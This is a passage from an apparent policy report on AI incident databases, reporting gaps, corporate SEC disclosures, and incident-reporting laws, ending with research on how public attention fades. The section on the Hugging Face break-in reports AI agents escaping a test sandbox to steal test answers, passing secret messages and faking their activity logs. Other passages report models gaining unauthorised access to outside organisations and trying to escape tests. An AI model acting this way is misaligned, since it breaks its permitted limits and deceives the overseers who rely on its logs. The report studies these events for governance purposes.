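A published report can still fail to reach a database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, AIID's correspondence with its contributors indicates that most submit articles they happen to come across, though some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to cover other languages. Richards and colleagues found that almost all the submitted reports were in English. A wrongful arrest that only a Bengali regional newspaper covers is therefore unlikely to become an AIID incident.

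AIM includes some of these stories. One of its entries, about Meta's collection of data on users under 18, is based on articles in Greek. But Jiao and colleagues say that AIM, AIAAIC and AIID all rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting.

Contributors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Seven AIID incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that the database's focus on police technology partly reflects the choices of a small team of editors, who submitted many of the reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI risks, warns that AIID also receives more reports when AI attracts more public attention, and may receive fewer about individual incidents as AI becomes routine.

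The scope filter removes harms that people have noticed and reported but that don't fit a definition. Agarwal and Nene criticise the EU AI Act for treating a failure in critical infrastructure as a "serious incident" only if the disruption is serious and irreversible. A phone network that slowly gets worse because its model is out of date would not qualify, and neither would one that gives some customers poorer service than others. The Act governs reports to authorities, but a public database with the same threshold would leave out the same harms.

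Researchers also apply their own scope filters. Jiao and colleagues included an incident only if the report had enough detail to code both the harm and the failure behind it. This rule is sensible, but it tends to exclude the victims whose cases were the most poorly documented. A later researcher with a different definition can recover the excluded reports, but a harm that nobody noticed leaves no report to recover.

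### Two studies of the incidents that get through

Studies of recorded incidents can't directly show what is missing, but the mix of incidents gives some idea of what gets through easily.

Richards and colleagues downloaded AIID on 10 March 2025, when it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted all the incidents by who suffered the harm and by whether the developer and deployer were known. Two of the three authors assigned the victim categories and checked each other's labels. The team then read the reports on 48 incidents that editors had tagged as having a response, usually from a company or from people demanding action, and looked for typical kinds of incident.

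Members of the public suffered harm in 39 per cent of the incidents, users of the system in 35 per cent, and vulnerable people in 34 per cent. The categories overlap, and "public" means people doing things they can't opt out of, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. Large technology companies developed or deployed the system in 35 per cent of incidents, and in 68 per cent of those where a single organisation did both. The study found at least 41 Tesla crashes and 44 scams or attempted scams, nearly all using deepfakes. These two very recognisable kinds of incident make up about 9 per cent of the database.

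The 34 per cent for vulnerable people doesn't show how well the database covers them, because nobody knows how many such harms happened. The large companies' share could be high because they have billions of users, because their systems fail more often, or because journalists would rather write about Google than about a payroll software firm. Richards and colleagues avoid claims about AI harms in general for these reasons.

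They also decided not to measure public interest by the number of reports on an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58. One prolific submitter described searching for more articles only until new ones stopped adding anything or time ran out.

Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. Of these, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. After a pilot, two researchers independently coded each incident for the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the main failure behind the incident, then resolved their disagreements.

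Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79, and the codebook's category for desensitisation had none. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation is a bigger problem for children than dependence on AI. A fake nude that spreads through a school is alarming, often illegal and easy to connect to AI, and it gives a journalist a clear story. A teenager's gradual withdrawal from friends because of a companion chatbot has none of these features. The coding may also partly explain the empty category, since each incident could have only one type of harm to the child and any second harm went uncounted.

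The study has other limits:

- Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance much as kappa does, was 0.73 for the categories of harm and 0.67 for the failures. Firm conclusions conventionally need more than 0.80, so the findings about what went wrong are provisional.
- The researchers did not code the country of each incident. They expect under-reported regions to be missing many cases but can't say how many.
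- No incident includes a child's own account. The information always came through someone else, such as a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. A child whom no adult believes is therefore very unlikely to appear.
- Because 86 per cent of the incidents come from AIM, the results depend heavily on which news AIM collects. The databases may also have recorded related events separately.

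### Doubtful and duplicate entries

Conversely, some entries record harms that nobody has established AI caused. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) describes one from the LLM Production Incident Tracker, a separate list of 48 incidents published by Axis Intelligence. On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer said she had not used generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. The tracker's entry accurately reports her denial but still lists generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's rules exclude judgments that don't establish the origin of false citations.

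The entry may be right, since her denial doesn't prove that AI was absent and chatbots are known to invent citations. But a count of documented AI failures should leave it out until there is better evidence. By contrast, New Mexico's highest court did say that ChatGPT had fabricated witnesses and police testimony in a murder appeal, according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*.

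The tracker's screening includes an automated check that must produce an exact quotation from the source. Newsroom America point out that a quotation can be exact and still not support its label. Allmendinger and colleagues also required a quotation for every label, so their list could contain the same kind of error, although their comparison with a human coder makes this less worrying.

The AI Incident Database expresses uncertainty through its wording. The title of its *Incident 1145*, about a brief filed by lawyers for the businessman Mike Lindell, includes both "reportedly" and "allegedly". Readers of the entry can see that the claim is uncertain, but yearly totals count it the same as a confirmed case. The combined list of 9,001 incidents has the same weakness, because its coding rules treat a harm alleged in a lawsuit, complaint or investigation as reported. A record-keeper could mark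 AI involvement as established, alleged or disputed, and publish totals with and without the alleged and disputed cases.

Duplicates can distort a narrow count even more. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were repeat entries, and others were "composite narratives", which describe a general pattern rather than one event. Removing both left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, so the apparent tenfold increase became a threefold one based on four cases. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide attract a lot of coverage, so AIM's duplication is probably less severe for most other topics.

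These extra entries might happen to offset the missing ones in the overall total, but they distort the mix of harms further. Duplicates pile up around famous companies and long court cases, which already pass the filters easily, but add no entries for the people with biased credit scores.

### When a biased record is still useful

Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. This seems right for broad categories, as long as the missing cases greatly outnumber the false and repeated ones. For a narrow category, someone has to check the entries before treating the count as a minimum. If 30 of 100 entries are duplicates or doubtful, the database supports a minimum of 70.

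A count of database entries can also be a valid minimum for one measure of harm but not another. The 77 AIM entries are a very safe lower bound for the number of harmful chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm in 2025, which Mengesha and colleagues estimate at about 4 million. They don't show that at least 77 people died or were injured, because the entries involve only three separate cases of physical harm.

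Comparing lower bounds from different years can be very misleading. For the same question, AIID's entries gave a minimum of 2 harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Both minimums can be correct, but they differ mostly because OpenAI published that figure. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the actual number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7.

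A lower bound is accurate but of almost no use for harms that rarely pass the filters. A minimum of zero, for example, is consistent with any number of actual cases. A regulator who ranked problems by their recorded minimum would put the biased credit score from the table, with 4 recorded cases per 1,000, far below the viral chatbot failure.

The other defence is that even a single case can help people prevent a repeat, as with the AI agent that reportedly tried to delete a researcher's emails. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues note that nobody had to confirm the alert before an armed response. Any school with a similar detector should require that confirmation.

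But many entries lack the detail to be this useful. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information. Its example is a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The recorded cause was "distributional bias", which gives an engineer very little idea of what to change. Richards and colleagues contrast such entries with Carl Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, but he could draw on public reports by official investigators, and most AI incidents have no such reports.

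The defence also fails when people use the recorded cases to decide which harms deserve attention. A school that planned its AI policy around the 1,331 incidents would have good reason to block apps that generate nude images and to have a person check weapon alerts. It would find much less about pupils who slowly come to depend on a companion chatbot, but that would not be evidence that such dependence is rare.

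## What companies disclose and what the law makes them report

Companies could fill many of the gaps in the public record, but they share very little of what they know. AIID's founder, Sean McGregor, hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections of incidents and pool them. Eight years later, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this hasn't happened, and mostly blames the legal risk of writing harms down.

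### Why a written record of harm is risky

Someone who sues for damages under American tort law has to establish a harm, and an incident report documents one. Suppose a company records that its chatbot encouraged a user to hurt herself, why this happened, and when the engineers found out. If another user later sues over something similar, that user's lawyers may be able to obtain the report through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. An honest, detailed report is the most useful to engineers and the most damaging in court. McGregor argues that the companies best able to understand AI failures are therefore the most reluctant to document them.

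The risk became more concrete in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the result. The chatbot company Character.AI has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits.

Companies record failures under names other than "incident". McGregor calls user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws "incident analogues". A company might have thousands of these but no document it calls an incident, so it could truthfully report zero incidents to an outsider who asked.

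McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. After the chatbot case, for example, the engineers might receive a new rule about how to respond to users in distress, but no memo about what happened to the user in that case. This could well prevent a repeat at that company, but its competitors would learn nothing from the incident, and it would not be added to the public record.

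The longer-term goal is a blameless safety culture like aviation's, in which people report failures because they know the purpose is to prevent more. Confidential reporting is a more limited step in that direction. The non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially report malicious acts such as model tampering and voice cloning, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that when reporting is voluntary, a company that reports gets more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. They suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for having looked hard for problems.

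But liability and publicity also make companies fix things. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Both changes followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. A person injured by an AI system may also need the evidence that a confidential scheme would keep private.

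The case for confidentiality is therefore strongest for near misses and failures that hurt nobody, since no victim needs the file and the company would probably not publish it otherwise. Confidential reports would still allow researchers to measure trends if whoever collects them regularly published totals under a fixed definition. No AI scheme has yet done this on a large scale.

### What companies tell their investors

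American securities law is one of the few bodies of law that require companies to make public statements about AI risk. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and can face liability if they mislead. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024, though many of the passages were generic.

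Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether such warnings match the harms that occur. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used systems involved in incidents on their combined list. They used language models to sort the AI risks named in the filings into the same 24 risk types from MIT's AI Risk Repository that they used for the incidents. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had an annual filing in force beforehand and filed another annual or quarterly report afterwards.

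For each of these incidents, the researchers checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began. They then checked whether its next filing disclosed the type, or whether the company reported the incident itself. This gives four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Disclosed before | Disclosed after | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
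| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the main outcomes, covered and missed. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed that type of risk in its filings before and after the incident, so the incident counts as covered. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk in either filing, so the incident counts as missed.

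An incident can count as "covered" even if the company's filings mention only the general type of risk. Alphabet, for example, disclosed that its AI might produce harmful output, but not that Gemini had told someone to die. In 45 per cent of covered incidents, the company involved left the relevant passage unchanged in its next filing, and in another 44 per cent it made changes that added nothing about that type of risk.

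#### Which harms companies leave out

Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Filings disclosed the risk type for 67 per cent of system failures, a category that includes errors, false information and security flaws. They did so for 2 per cent (4 of 169) of what the study calls social system harms, which were cases of disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentration of power.

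Companies might simply list more technical risks, so the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. Companies would then have disclosed 29 per cent of social harms in advance, compared with the 1 per cent they actually disclosed.

The most plausible explanation is that companies warn investors about harms that could cost them money. A driver injured in a Tesla can sue Tesla, but it is hard for any one person to sue over a decline in the quality of public debate. Discrimination and privacy violations fit this pattern too. Their victims can complain or claim compensation, and filings cover these harms better than social ones. However, the study examined filings rather than costs, so it can't rule out that some social harms create financial risks that companies fail to disclose.

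A company's size probably also affects what it discloses. Tesla had previously disclosed the risk type for 93 per cent of its incidents, mostly because it warned about accidents involving driver assistance. Amazon had done so for 8 of 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72. A failure that would worry Tesla's investors may be too small to matter to Amazon's, so these figures are a poor guide to which company is more honest.

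#### The improvement since 2022

The share of missed incidents fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026 because more incidents were disclosed. Disclosed incidents rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 a quarter in the first half of 2026, while missed incidents stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter.

Part of the improvement therefore comes from growth in the kinds of incident that companies already warn about. Alphabet accounted for 165 of the 307 system failures disclosed from 2024 to 2026. Companies also added new warnings. Among incidents of discrimination or toxic content that demeaned groups, the missed share fell from 85 per cent before 2024 to 3 per cent since. For social system harms, it fell only from 99 to 96 per cent.

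A longer list of warnings reduces the missed share even if companies say no more about actual incidents. Something similar happened with cybersecurity. SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk whatever their exposure, and their warnings then became less closely linked to later breaches, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. If every large company eventually lists all 24 types of AI risk, the missed share will be zero, but the filings won't help readers tell which harms occurred.

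#### The limits of matching by risk type

The headline figure of 50 per cent also depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. The share of incidents missed falls to 42 per cent with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26 per cent if a warning about any AI harm counts as a match for every incident.

Counting an incident as covered only if the matched passage describes the particular system would raise the share of missed incidents to well above half. Coders checked 94 covered incidents and agreed that the passage described the harm in 89, but almost half of those 89 matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

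The sample is also far from typical of AI incidents. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC. The study excluded OpenAI because it was privately held, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Malicious use makes up 43 per cent of the full list but only 8 per cent of the matched incidents.

### A stricter test on 307 incidents

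Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, asked the narrower question of whether the incident itself appears in a company's filings. They registered their plan in advance and started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. After applying rules for assigning each incident to one company, they had 307 incidents involving 21 companies listed in the United States. They searched each company's filings for the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found:

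| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Generic language about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The bottom two rows, 300 incidents in all, are the "disclosure shadow" of the title. In 194 of the 278 cases with generic language, that language matched either the technology or the harm but not both. A filing could count, for example, if it discussed chatbots but not the kind of harm the chatbot had done.

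Companies mostly disclosed incidents that had affected their accounts or led to formal legal action. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. Severity had no detectable effect on disclosure. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones. But with only seven disclosures in total, the study had a 23 per cent chance of detecting even a threefold difference, so this result is very weak evidence about whether severity matters.

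Keyword searches might have missed some disclosures, so the researchers read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the 300 incidents. They found no missed disclosures, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7 per cent. The share of undisclosed incidents stayed between 92.5 and 99 per cent under every alternative method they tried.

The two studies found similar rates of self-reporting by companies, 1.3 per cent in the smaller study and 1.7 per cent in the larger, but they aren't fully independent because both draw on AIID. Both also start from incidents that somebody else had already made public. Neither would have counted a failure that Meta revealed but no journalist knew about, and neither can be used to estimate how many failures only the companies know about. Neither study claims that companies broke the law, since many of the incidents may not have been material.

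One proposed remedy is to treat AI incidents like cyberattacks. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, point to the SEC's 2023 rule that companies must report material cyber events within four days. A similar rule for AI would produce dated, public reports of specific events, which would greatly help anyone keeping a record. It would probably still leave out most social harms, because it would cover only material incidents.

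### Who must report what, and to whom

Laws written specifically for AI incidents require reports whether or not investors would care about the incident, but they cover only a small set of serious events, and most of the reports go to officials.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Act doesn't require a public report |
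| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Authority in the member state where the incident occurred | The Act doesn't require a public report |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state (in California, the Office of Emergency Services) | In California, not the reports themselves |

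The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Under Article 73, companies generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died, and two for the most severe or widespread cases. The maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

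Article 55 only requires a report "without undue delay", but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies that sign it five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The European Commission has tried to reduce the fear of self-incrimination. Its guidance states that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This helps, but it doesn't obviously stop a claimant from using the facts in the report.

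California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for large developers at $1 million per violation. Members of the public can also submit reports, according to Sidley, but nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request. According to CalMatters (2025), the state shares them with the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, and the Office of Emergency Services will produce its own report on the incidents from 2027. An AIID editor could therefore learn from the office's report that California had received, say, six incident reports, but not whether any of those incidents were already in the database.

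Even such a total could be hard to compare over time. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, lets the state office designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent, even if that rule sends no reports to California. If companies then reported to the federal government instead, the state's count would drop even if incidents happened just as often.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so the three states' figures would at least cover the same kind of event. But Arnold and Llerena worry about what will happen to the information, because some state laws restrict what agencies can share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, and a state agency may not have the expertise to do much with the information alone.

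#### The federal gap

No general federal rule requires companies to report AI incidents, although narrower rules exist, such as mandatory crash reporting for automated vehicles. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has called for a national incident database, and Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists several research organisations that back the idea.

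A member of the House introduced H.R. 9333 in mid-June 2026. The bill would define terms ranging from hazards and vulnerabilities to accidents and catastrophes, and set out a path to federal incident reporting that starts with voluntary measures. McGregor welcomed the bill but expected difficult political arguments over its terms and thresholds. In September, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

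It is politically easier for governments to collect reports of security flaws than of harms. They have coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies generally accept that this helps everyone. A government list of people hurt by AI products would be much less welcome, because it could help those people sue. McGregor therefore recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and clearly label the data as such. Without that label, later readers could mistake a federal count of hacked chatbots for a count of AI harm, even though it would exclude harms such as wrongful arrests and biased credit scores.

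### What the Hugging Face break-in revealed about the laws

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know which model was behind the attack, according to *The Courtesy Regime*. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. They had escaped from a closed test environment during an internal evaluation of hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

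The public learned of this because the victim noticed the attack and disclosed it, and because OpenAI then came forward. No reporting law appears to have prompted either disclosure. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena had already explained in July why it might not. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth doesn't, but it applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths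 or $1 billion in damage.

In July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The evaluation was meant to bring out hacking skills in a controlled environment, and as far as anyone knew it wasn't designed to produce an attack on a real company. The last condition was the hardest to satisfy, because the break-in had injured nobody and done limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena also object that officials would often need a report to find out whether the conditions hold, but the company only has to send one if they do.

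Later in August, after the hearing, the evaluation organisation METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This stronger evidence of deception makes the first condition look much easier to meet. It doesn't establish whether the break-in showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, so the state might well have given the same answer.

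METR had access only because OpenAI agreed to it. Mission Local reports that the investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A voluntary account can therefore be detailed and still omit what a regulator would most want to know. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI itself asked California that month to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed.

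#### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The Next Web identifies a possible gap, because Article 55 applies once a company has put a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, was also involved, so the AI Office could reasonably argue that Article 55 still applies.

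The EU AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests to Anthropic followed an incident in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

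OpenAI filed an EU incident report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, but nobody has explained which obligation it was filing under. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. A count of formal EU reports would therefore include the wiki incident but not RubyGems, and that difference would reflect how OpenAI handled the paperwork at least as much as how serious the two incidents were.

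### Tens of thousands of internal incidents

On 26 September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the companies' models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). The sources expected the total to grow.

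AIID has fewer than 2,000 incidents for all companies and all years, but it and the internal count measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the public sees only a few per cent of AI incidents. The internal count includes models that got past their guardrails, escaped from test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring. It combines real-world events with tests, including some in which the companies were deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, and it includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm.

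Few of these events would qualify as incidents under the OECD's criteria, because most did no known harm, or under AIID's, because a test environment that contains the AI's actions counts as a built-in safeguard. Some would still belong in a public database. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, which is a harm to real people.

The number also depends heavily on how much the companies test, so a company that tested very little would have the lowest count. Mills reports that they carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. At 4 per cent, for example, 500,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents.

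It is also unclear what counts as one incident. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. That could count as one incident or 700, and the Axios report gives no rule for deciding. It also doesn't break the total down by company, severity or year.

The number also leaves out most of what the public databases record. It comes from investigations into how the models behave, which can miss a voice-cloning scam or a biased hiring decision because the model may have done exactly what its user asked. If tens of thousands of security incidents were added to a list of AI harms, they would far outnumber those cases without showing how common such cases are.

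Published test rates are more informative than the total. Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5.5 model reports that the model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, in adversarial experiments where the task was impossible without escaping. Because this figure is a share of runs under described conditions, a reader could compare it with the result for Anthropic's next model if the company ran the same experiment again. Neither rate would show how often the models try to escape in ordinary use.

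## How public attention to past failures fades

People soon begin to lose interest in a failure once it is public. This affects a long-run record of AI harm in two ways. Most databases depend on journalists, who write less about a kind of harm once it stops being news. And people asked whether AI does more harm than it used to will answer partly from memory, and they remember some failures much better than others.

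### Coverage, look-ups and recall

"Attention" can mean news coverage, the articles and searches people turn to, or the events people can recall when asked. Coverage influences the other two, probably more for AI than for most subjects. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that news has an especially strong effect on opinion about new technologies, because most people have little direct experience of them.

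Page views, news coverage and public memory can change independently. Someone who followed the Dutch childcare benefits affair closely has no need to look it up, so page views can fall while people still remember the affair well. A student who reads about an old chatbot failure for an essay adds a page view without remembering the failure. A newspaper can mark an anniversary that hardly any of its readers had thought about.

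Recall tests measure memory most directly. In *Forgetting the Presidents* (2014), the psychologists Roediger and DeSoto asked several generations of American students to write down as many presidents as they could. The students did well on the first few and the most recent, and poorly on most of those in between. But recall tests are slow and expensive. Wikipedia publishes daily view counts for every article, which correlate strongly with Google searches on the same subjects. Most large studies therefore measure how often people look up an event, and several use plane crashes, which have a clear date, place and death toll.

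### How fast interest in a plane crash falls

García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, collected 1,496 English and 488 Spanish Wikipedia articles about aircraft accidents and incidents. They used 206 of the English articles and 80 of the Spanish ones to measure how interest declined. They adjusted each article's daily views for Wikipedia's overall traffic and tracked them for 50 days after the peak. They fitted three connected straight lines to the logarithm of the views, and software chose the two days on which the slope changed. A straight line on this scale means an article's views fall by the same percentage every day.

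The first, steep decline in readership usually ended 3 to 10 days after the peak. Neither its speed nor its length was clearly related to the number of deaths. A crash that killed 200 people might draw far more readers at its peak than one that killed 20, but readership fell at about the same percentage rate.

The number of deaths affected the height of the peak only for the worst crashes. In the English edition, deaths and peak views were unrelated below about 40 deaths and strongly correlated above that (r = 0.71). The figure of 40 is rough, because the researchers chose it by looking at the chart and only 38 crashes lay above it.

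Attention also depended heavily on the airline's region. With the number of deaths held constant, a crash involving a North American airline drew about 47 times as many readers in the English edition as one involving an African airline, and twice as many as one involving a European airline. In the Spanish edition, crashes involving Latin American airlines drew the most attention, 48 times as much as African crashes and 5 times as much as North American ones. These ratios are imprecise, because deaths and region together explained only 28 per cent of the variation in the English edition and 12 per cent in the Spanish. The gap between North American and African crashes in the English edition may be an underestimate, because the researchers removed two African crashes that drew unusually little attention for their death tolls.

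Wikipedia also has gaps. A 1981 crash killed Ecuador's president, Jaime Roldós, and its cause is still disputed, but the study could not include the flight because it had no article. Another 71 crashes had a Spanish article but no English one. A researcher who used English Wikipedia to measure how well the world remembers AI failures would probably underestimate memory of the Dutch affair for the same reason.

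### How a new crash revives old ones

Interest in an old failure can return when something similar happens. In *The memory remains*, García-Gavilanes, Mollgaard and colleagues (2017) paired 98 crashes from 2008 to 2016 with older ones, which gave 84,761 pairs. For each pair, they counted the older article's views in the week after the new crash's article appeared, then subtracted the number expected from the older article's average over the previous year.

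In March 2015, for example, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew his plane into a mountain in the Alps. Views of the article on American Airlines Flight 587, which had crashed in New York in November 2001, rose the same day and stayed high for several days. Neither article linked to the other.

The researchers looked most closely at the 11 new crashes with the largest effects, because daily noise obscured those of the others. Articles on these 11 crashes received 7.4 million views in their first weeks, while articles on older crashes gained an estimated 10.5 million extra views. The old crashes thus gained 1.42 times as much attention as the new ones received, give or take about 0.26. Without the 75 pairs of articles joined by a direct link, the ratio was 0.96.

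After a new crash, articles about older crashes gained the most views if people were already reading them. An article with ten times the usual traffic of another gained about 17 times as many extra views. Articles about similar or recent crashes also gained more, and the effect had nearly disappeared for crashes over 45 years old. Yasseri (2017), in *Collective Memory in the Digital Age*, gives the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship shot down in 1988. Few people seemed to remember it until a missile hit Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014.

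Wikipedia articles on old crashes with no deaths gained an average of 1,112 extra views, while those on crashes with around 20 deaths gained 159. This is probably because a harmless incident has to be remarkable to get an article at all. In 1940, for example, two planes collided over Brocklesby in Australia, locked together and landed safely. A few strange near misses involving AI may similarly become better known than many ordinary injuries.

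A new terrorist attack can similarly renew attention to an earlier one. *Terrorist attacks sharpen the binary perception of "Us" vs. "Them"* found that the 2017 Manchester bombing greatly increased views of the article on a 2016 attack in Magnanville, France. Two attacks in London that spring had a smaller effect, and attacks in Stockholm and St Petersburg had none.

These extra views may not come from readers' own memories. The crash researchers accounted for links within Wikipedia, but many readers may have looked up the older crash for the first time because journalists mentioned it in the news. Either way, a burst of interest in an old AI failure is not evidence that the failure did more harm than people had thought.

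### A model with two kinds of memory

Researchers on collective memory distinguish communicative memory, which people keep alive by talking, from cultural memory, which depends on records such as books, reports and films. In 2019, Candia and colleagues turned this distinction into a simple model. Attention starts as conversation, u. Some of the conversation dies away at a rate p, and some of it turns into attention to records, v, at a rate r. Attention to records then fades at a slower rate, q:

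**du/dt = −(p + r)u**

**dv/dt = ru − qv**

If there are N units of conversation at the start and no records, total attention after a time t is:

**S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + r e^(−qt)]**

- S(t) is the total attention, u + v, at time t after the event.
- N is the attention at the start.
- p is the rate at which conversation ends without leaving a record.
- r is the rate at which conversation turns into records.
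- q is the rate at which people lose interest in the records.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

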